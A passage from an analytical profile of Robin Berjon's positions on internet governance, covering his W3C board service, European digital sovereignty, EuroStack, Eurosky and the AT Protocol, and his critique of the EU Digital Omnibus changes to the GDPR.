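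Berjon admits that such bodies might turn out as undemocratic as the International Monetary Fund or the World Trade Organization. He hopes to make them more democratic by experimenting with citizens' assemblies and other methods, but he doesn't settle who would sit on the bodies at the start. This is a serious gap because the bodies could tax and exclude companies.

### The dispute over multistakeholder governance

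Defenders of the existing system can point out that since the 1990s companies, engineers, civil society and governments have jointly managed the internet's addresses, domain names and basic protocols, mostly through voluntary standards, and that the network has grown to billions of users without breaking apart. The Internet Governance Project's *The power to govern ourselves* (2024) puts this experience at almost thirty years, but still asks whether "multistakeholder" describes a real shift in governance or is just a catchword.

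The argument became urgent in 2024, when the United Nations was drafting its Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared principles for the digital world. Berjon signed an open letter that members of the internet governance community sent to the Secretary-General in July. The signatories feared the draft was moving away from an "enormously successful" multistakeholder practice towards one centred on governments. The Global Digital Justice Forum replied that a "cyberlibertarian vision of yesteryears" was at the root of the problems.

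In *The Struggle Over Digital Infrastructure*, published in Tech Policy Press in September, Berjon (2024) said he was a signatory but agreed with much of the reply. He wrote that anyone who had used the internet in the past decade might wonder where to find this enormous success, and that to him it looked more like a failed state. He had not changed sides because he thought the most likely alternative was worse, since governments that wanted to escape the American platforms might give the money and power to telephone companies.

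France had already tried something similar. In 1976 the French network pioneer Louis Pouzin warned that governments might let their telephone monopolies take over data processing to check IBM, and would only destroy smaller firms. France went on to build Minitel, which put a free terminal in any household that wanted one. It was very popular for a time, but the national operator had to approve every service and took a cut of each transaction. Minitel couldn't compete once people could get on the web. Berjon wanted governments to fund open infrastructure and help run it, without giving anyone that operator's power to approve what others build.

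UN member states adopted the Compact later that month, committing to keep internet governance multistakeholder. The signatories had asked for this commitment, but the Compact did not create institutions like those Berjon wanted.

*Sustaining the Commons in an Age of Digital Sovereignty* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives a fuller defence of limited institutions. Ibrahim works for RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Ibrahim argues that such registries work because their job is narrow and predictable, and that they would lose trust if governments used them for unrelated ends. RIPE NCC refused such a use in 2022, when Ukraine asked it to withdraw addresses from Russian networks. Ibrahim shares the worry about dependence on a few cloud and software companies, but sees it as a problem with what people have built on top of the internet, which needs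 a different remedy. Large providers can also be useful, since a school or hospital is often safer with a professional host than with its own server, as long as it can switch.

Berjon counts search, browsers and social media as infrastructure, while Ibrahim separates them from the internet itself, and much of the dispute stems from this difference. The successes that the defenders cite are mostly in addresses and protocols, so they don't show that anyone governs search or browsers well. The bodies behind those successes also have very limited powers, so their record is weak evidence for institutions that can tax and exclude. Separate bodies for each sector would meet part of Ibrahim's concern, because a dispute over advertising need not affect the address system. The phone screen is harder to defend because it would let one powerful jurisdiction trigger rules for everybody, which is close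 to what opponents of state control fear.

### On the W3C board

While writing these essays, Berjon was also helping to govern W3C, one of the bodies he criticised. W3C had operated through four host institutions in the United States, France, Japan and China until January 2023, when it became a single non-profit organisation with a board. Its members elected seven directors, including Berjon, for terms from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2024 (Van der Hiel, 2022). The hosts filled four more seats. The board has the final say on strategy and is legally responsible for the organisation.

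Berjon was vice-chair for at least part of that term, under David Singer, whom TetraLogical (2024) names as chair. His exact dates in the post are unclear. By September 2024, PPC Land's *W3C elects new Board of Directors* (2024) described another director, Léonie Watson, as vice-chair, so he had either left the post or was sharing it. He was not among the eleven candidates in that month's election, and the new board took over on 26 September, according to W3C's *Consortium Members elect Board of Directors* (2024).

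Berjon had explained earlier that year why he still gave W3C so much of his time. He thought parts of it worked and the rest could be fixed, and he wanted to preserve its royalty-free patents, testing and specialist reviews. But in *The Infrastructure Shock*, published the month his term ended, he accused an "entrenched clique" of denying the wider community a say and resisting even a public venue for discussing better governance. He named nobody and described no particular decision, so the accusation is hard to check. It fits a more general view in his summary of another 2024 essay, "Transmutations", where he wrote that a small group tends to end up in control of open-source and standards projects, which then become hard to change.

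W3C describes a more open organisation. In 2023 it updated its rules to transfer powers from its Director, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, to its staff and elected groups. Tantek Çelik, who joined W3C's Advisory Board in 2013, wrote in 2023 that he had set up a public page linking to the new board's meetings and minutes. The openness has limits, since W3C's *Board of Directors* lists a restricted mailing-list archive and a members-only home page. More importantly, only members, mostly organisations that pay a fee, can vote for directors. W3C can show that its board is accountable to its members, but Berjon's complaint concerned people who are not members.

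Two years later, several candidates for the board described serious problems, though not a clique. In statements published by W3C (2026), Theresa O'Connor of Apple warned that a board made up only of insiders might miss problems it was too close to, and asked for outside directors. The bylaws allow the board to appoint two, but the board's page listed none. Florian Rivoal, who chaired the finance committee, wrote that some financial issues "took far too long to uncover" and that W3C needed to rebuild trust. Watson (2026), in *Léonie Watson nomination statement*, mentioned falling membership and a "financial predicament". Rivoal and Watson were sitting directors and had some reason to play the problems down, although candidates may also exaggerate a crisis to win votes. Rivoal wanted to re-engage W3C's members, not the wider public that Berjon had wanted to bring in.

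## European digital policy: sovereignty, social media and data law

Since leaving the W3C board, Berjon has written mostly about Europe's dependence on American technology companies. His main statement on the subject, *Digital Sovereignty* (February 2025), grew out of talks he had given to policymakers. It defines digital sovereignty as "the exercise of authority or power over the digital sphere". By that definition, Apple and Google already have a good deal of it, and Berjon wants democratic societies to take it back.

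The essay is mainly about structural power, the power to set the rules of a system that others depend on. For example, a high-street shop that also sells through an online marketplace has to accept ranking rules and fees it has no say in. Berjon had spent most of his career on data governance and technical standards, but he now argues that both are secondary, because whoever holds structural power can steer them. He also mentions "the blackmailing of Ukraine". A few days before the essay appeared, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised cutting off Starlink, the satellite service Ukraine's army relied on, unless Ukraine signed a minerals deal. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, denied the report.

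### A test for infrastructure

Berjon objects to only some of the companies that set rules, and he identifies them with a test adapted from the legal scholars Brett Frischmann and K. Sabeel Rahman. Under this test, a service is an "infrastructural good" if it is hard to replace, people use it for many different purposes, and losing access to it harms them.

WhatsApp passes the test. Signal may be the better messaging service, but a person who switches alone has nobody to write to until their contacts switch too. Families, school classes and small businesses organise themselves on WhatsApp, and a parent without it misses messages about tomorrow's school trip. A player who loses access to a video game loses only a pastime and has thousands of other games to choose from, although the game's designer also sets rules that players can't change.

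The three conditions matter together. If users could easily replace a service, competition would restrain its owner. If users all used it for the same thing, they could organise against the owner more easily, as taxi drivers might against a dispatch company. And if they could do without it, the owner's rules would hardly matter.

Berjon lists many services that pass the test, including search, browsers, email, operating systems, app stores, payments, advertising networks and cloud computing. But all three conditions are matters of degree, and he sets no threshold. Email, for example, is essential and has endless uses, but a person can change provider and still write to everyone. The test is more useful for identifying what a society depends on than which companies have too much power over it.

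### Why the usual remedies fall short

Berjon thinks regulation is necessary but too coarse to be enough on its own. A company that runs an app store constantly decides which apps to show first and which to reject. A law can limit those decisions in general terms, but an underfunded regulator can't check them one by one, so he expects the company to win most of the time. He also complains that lawmakers have treated digital services as consumer goods and asked mainly whether they are safe. That is less true of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which the essay doesn't discuss. Since March 2024, the act has required the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors.

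Berjon has worked in open source for almost thirty years, but he is critical of it. Most projects fail, he writes, and "open sourcing the sewage system won't flush the toilet". Publishing a search engine's code does not provide the computers to run it or the users to pay for it. Grants for innovation have a similar problem. When infrastructure has a single owner, a government can pay to improve it, but the owner still decides who uses it.

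National champions have a poor record too. In 2005 France and Germany announced Quaero, a publicly funded answer to Google, but Germany pulled out the following year and Quaero never gave Google much competition. Berjon makes an exception for services close to what the state already does, such as identity and payments, though people still need a reason to use them. Local data centres help with jurisdiction, but an American company that owns and runs one in Frankfurt still decides what the software does, and he expects such companies to sell the arrangement as "sovereign".

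His alternative is to divide each service into parts small enough for different organisations to run and govern, so that nobody has to build a European Facebook all at once. His model is Bluesky's AT Protocol. One server stores a person's account and posts, a relay collects new posts from all such servers, another service sorts them into feeds, and an app displays the feeds. If the company behind the app changes its rules, users can open the same account in a different app and keep their followers.

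For marketplaces, he recommends Beckn, an open protocol from India that lets buyers and sellers deal with each other through different apps. The ride-hailing app Namma Yatri uses it in Bengaluru, and its drivers pay a small fixed fee instead of a share of every fare. Governments would pay for shared infrastructure, or help to start it, and private companies would build products on top. He wants each project to begin with systems that already work and to explain how it will win users, and he calls any project that can't do so "vapourware".

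He also wants the law to regulate browsers and operating systems, the user agents whose duties he helped define at W3C, and he suggested using the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to do this. The Commission proposed the act on 11 November 2026. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė lists dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation among its subjects, all of which concern how services treat consumers. The list does not include a browser's duty of loyalty.

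### How much AI matters

Berjon devoted one paragraph of the essay to artificial intelligence. He wrote that it raised real strategic concerns but was "less strategic than the hype would indicate", and that the best AI in the world would achieve nothing in "a world of captured infrastructure".

The first of these judgements now looks weak. AI systems have since become able to do long pieces of skilled work in software, science and mathematics, so a government worried about foreign dependence has good reason to put them near the top of its list. The second has held up better, though "nothing" was always too strong, since hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT although OpenAI owned neither a phone system nor a major browser. Still, a company that owns the phone, the browser or the search page can put its own assistant ahead of its competitors'. It can also use other people's work to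 answer questions. Pliauškaitė reports that, in a non-binding opinion in November 2026, an adviser to the EU's top court concluded that chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they use articles to answer users in real time.

Berjon gave AI less weight than his own test supports. A leading model costs an enormous amount to build, people use it for almost everything, and a firm that has rebuilt its work around one would suffer if it lost access. AI doesn't fully pass the test because several companies offer comparable models and a user can often switch in an afternoon. If that changes, AI will belong on his list beside search.

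Berjon is a senior fellow at the Public AI network, which promotes AI run in the public interest, but AI has not become his main subject. The 2026 essays on his blog deal with interoperability, social media and data law.

### EuroStack and the case against sovereignty

Berjon co-wrote the original pitch for EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure built by companies and governments together. His co-authors included the competition economist Cristina Caffarra and Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament. EuroStack has done more to influence debate in Brussels than to build infrastructure. In March 2025 about a hundred companies and associations, including Airbus, signed a letter to the European Commission supporting EuroStack's ideas. Berjon also wrote about European digital policy for general readers, in opinion articles for Politico in July 2025 and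 Le Monde in May 2026.

Opponents of digital sovereignty mainly fear how governments will use it. Russia passed a "sovereign internet" law in 2019 that lets the state control traffic centrally and cut the country off from the global network. A European government that built similar controls for good reasons would leave them to its successors. Even without censorship, if each country writes its own rules, a small company that now serves the world from one website would have to satisfy dozens of authorities, which is much easier for Google. And if public bodies must buy local products, taxpayers may get worse software at a higher price, and other countries may shut out European firms in return. American companies have a commercial interest in this last argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Agence Europe's *AmCham EU urges Commission to propose 'omnibus' digital simplification text taking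 account* reported that their Brussels lobby asked in July 2025 for EU digital law to respect "technological openness".

Berjon accepts that the word "sovereignty" has a bad reputation and that some of it is deserved. On state control, he argues that a state can have authority over a system without running it, since democracies often use their authority to keep things open. He wants many decision-making centres with limited powers, and he wants the state to disperse power and help others cooperate. On fragmentation, he says countries should choose to build together, and common protocols do let services in different countries work with each other.

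Berjon's answer on protectionism is weaker. He rejects national champions, but the EuroStack letter asked for public bodies to buy part of their technology from European suppliers, which is a preference by nationality no matter how open the software is. A temporary preference might be justified if it produced services that people could later choose freely, but someone would have to end it on time, against the wishes of the firms that had come to depend on it.

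### Free Our Feeds and Eurosky

Berjon's ideas have come closest to a working service in social media. In January 2025 he was one of the backers of Free Our Feeds, a campaign to raise $30 million over three years for AT Protocol infrastructure that Bluesky would not control. Bluesky had designed the protocol so that anyone could run its parts, but at the time the company ran nearly all of them itself.

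Eurosky, which he has also promoted, set out to run them in Europe. Euronews (2026) described it at its April launch as an identity and hosting service, not a social media platform, but in June it released its own app, mu. By October, according to Eurosky's *The social internet, rebuilt in Europe*, it was operating account servers, a relay and a service for search and feeds, all under a Dutch non-profit foundation. It also keeps a European copy of the directory that links names to accounts. The copy is useful if the original goes offline, but it doesn't give Eurosky control over the original.

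Eurosky has few users. PDS MOOver's *Move your Atmosphere account to Eurosky Social*, a tool for changing servers, showed 28,762 accounts there in mid-October, compared with more than 40 million registered on Bluesky. By the end of November, Eurosky was approaching 10,000 active users a day, according to Ireland on mu/Eurosky/Bluesky's *Despite hopes for EU sovereignty, just 2% of MEPs on the Atmosphere* (2026). If both figures are right, perhaps a third of its accounts are active on any given day, which would be a loyal following. Another European network, eYou, announced 75,000 registered users six weeks after opening (Romania Insider's *European social media network eYou surpasses 75,000 users six weeks after launch* (2026)). Eurosky asks for donations on its home page but doesn't say there how much it has raised.

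Few members of the European Parliament use Eurosky, though they ought to be the easiest people to win over. Of the 720 members, 213 have accounts on the AT Protocol network. Of those, 208 keep their accounts on Bluesky's American servers and three use Eurosky. The Parliament's president chose W Social, a commercial Swedish rival that Ursula von der Leyen has also joined.

TechRound objects that people join a social network because other people are already there, and points to Mastodon, which has about a million active users after ten years. Eurosky partly avoids this problem because its users can follow and reply to everybody on Bluesky. But this also removes the reason to move, since an account on a European server looks and works much like one on an American server until something goes wrong with the American one. Berjon's own rule is that every project needs a credible path to adoption,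 and Eurosky has not yet found one that reaches beyond people who already care where their data is stored.

Eurosky wants to build a content moderation system that European developers could license, so that a three-person company could launch a social app without hiring moderators. More than a hundred organisations have signed *The European Social Stack*, a European.Social declaration that names Eurosky and calls on public bodies to publish first on open European networks. If ministries and broadcasters did so, their audiences would have a reason to join those networks.

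Berjon advises governments on a field in which he has his own projects. He recommends the AT Protocol to policymakers, and he drafted DASL, which shares the protocol's data formats. Eurosky's co-lead, Sherif Elsayed-Ali, is a fellow of the Future of Technology Institute, with which Berjon is also affiliated. In September 2026 Berjon's consultancy announced testimony to a Council of Europe expert committee on media regulators. He is open about these roles, and his practical experience adds to the value of his advice, but he isn't a disinterested judge of which protocol Europe should fund.

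### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. EESC's *Digital Omnibus* explains that it consists of two regulations, one on AI and one mostly on data. The second would change the GDPR. Berjon wrote a report on it, *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, for the people who will negotiate the final text. His company, Supramundane Agency, published the report in September 2026.

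In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon supports two of the changes. Article 88a would let websites store or read data on a visitor's device without asking in more cases. Article 88b would give legal force to automated privacy signals much like Global Privacy Control. He says media companies would also earn more from advertising under such a system. The Commission was evidently less sure of this, since it exempted news media from having to obey the signals.

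He opposes most of the rest. Under the proposed definition of personal data, information about a person would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying them, even if another company could. A data broker with a list of phone locations, each attached to an advertising number instead of a name, might then argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. But a buyer who sees that one phone is at an air base during the day and at a certain house at night can soon work out whose it is.

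Berjon therefore treats the definition as a security matter. He cites the tracking of American soldiers through advertising data during the Iran war. Good evidence from Europe also supports this view. In 2024 journalists at netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained a broker's free sample of 3.6 billion phone locations from Germany and used it to track people who worked at military and intelligence sites. That happened under the present definition, so keeping it will not protect anyone unless regulators enforce it. But a narrower definition would give brokers a defence they now lack.

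The Commission also wants to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data without asking for consent where they have a "legitimate interest", and to permit some use of sensitive data such as health information. Berjon argues that this favours large foreign companies, which already hold the most data and can afford lawyers to deal with the uncertainty. Meta began training AI on European adults' public posts in May 2025, citing legitimate interest, after a German court refused to stop it. The case supports both the Commission's claim that it is mostly writing down existing law and Berjon's argument that large foreign companies benefit.

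He also objects to giving companies new grounds to refuse people who ask for a copy of their data. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. This example appears with Turki's November 2026 report in *Digitaler Omnibus* on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

Berjon weighs these costs against the expected savings. He writes that, by the Commission's own evaluation, the omnibus packages, including the digital one, would together save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, or about 0.07 per cent of EU GDP. The European Commission (2025) put the savings from the digital measures at up to €5 billion by 2029. It also expected as much as €150 billion a year from digital wallets for businesses, but a company can have a wallet without any change to the definition of personal data. Berjon's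 figure excludes any gains to Europe from new AI products, the benefit supporters care about most and the hardest to estimate.

Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the GDPR changes, told a privacy conference in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation". He said the amendments largely followed court rulings and the opinions of the European Data Protection Board (Duball, in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). But the Board had opposed the new definition of personal data in a joint opinion with the EU's data protection supervisor, who said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

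Much of industry has the opposite complaint to Berjon's. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Omnibus*, a campaign page from the technology companies' association, says that the proposal "does not do the job" and puts the yearly cost of complying with EU regulation at €500 billion. The €12 billion is a little over 2 per cent of that. Berjon can argue that such a small amount cannot justify weakening a fundamental right, while the companies can use it to argue for deeper cuts.

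The member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. It left out the reform Berjon liked best but matched his view on the one he considered most dangerous.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Berjon | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies and device access (Article 88a) | New rules in the GDPR, with fewer requests for consent | For | Keeps the older ePrivacy rules but adds exceptions, for example for audience measurement |
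| Privacy signals (Article 88b) | Websites must obey a choice made in the browser | For | Rejects them |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Against | Keeps the present definition and adds rules on data stripped of names |
| AI training | Allowed on the basis of legitimate interest | Against | Allowed, with safeguards and a right to object |

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France had led the resistance to browser signals because they feared the effect on European businesses. Under the Council's version, a website that has received an answer about cookies must wait four months before asking again. Readers would see fewer banners but would still have to refuse each site separately, which was Berjon's complaint in 2021.

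The Parliament must still adopt its own position and negotiate with the Council and the Commission before anything is final. Its members have tabled more than a thousand amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The target was February 2027, but Zenner, Berjon's EuroStack co-author, told the November conference that he expected the talks to take longer. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its negotiations after disagreements within the largest group, the centre-right EPP.
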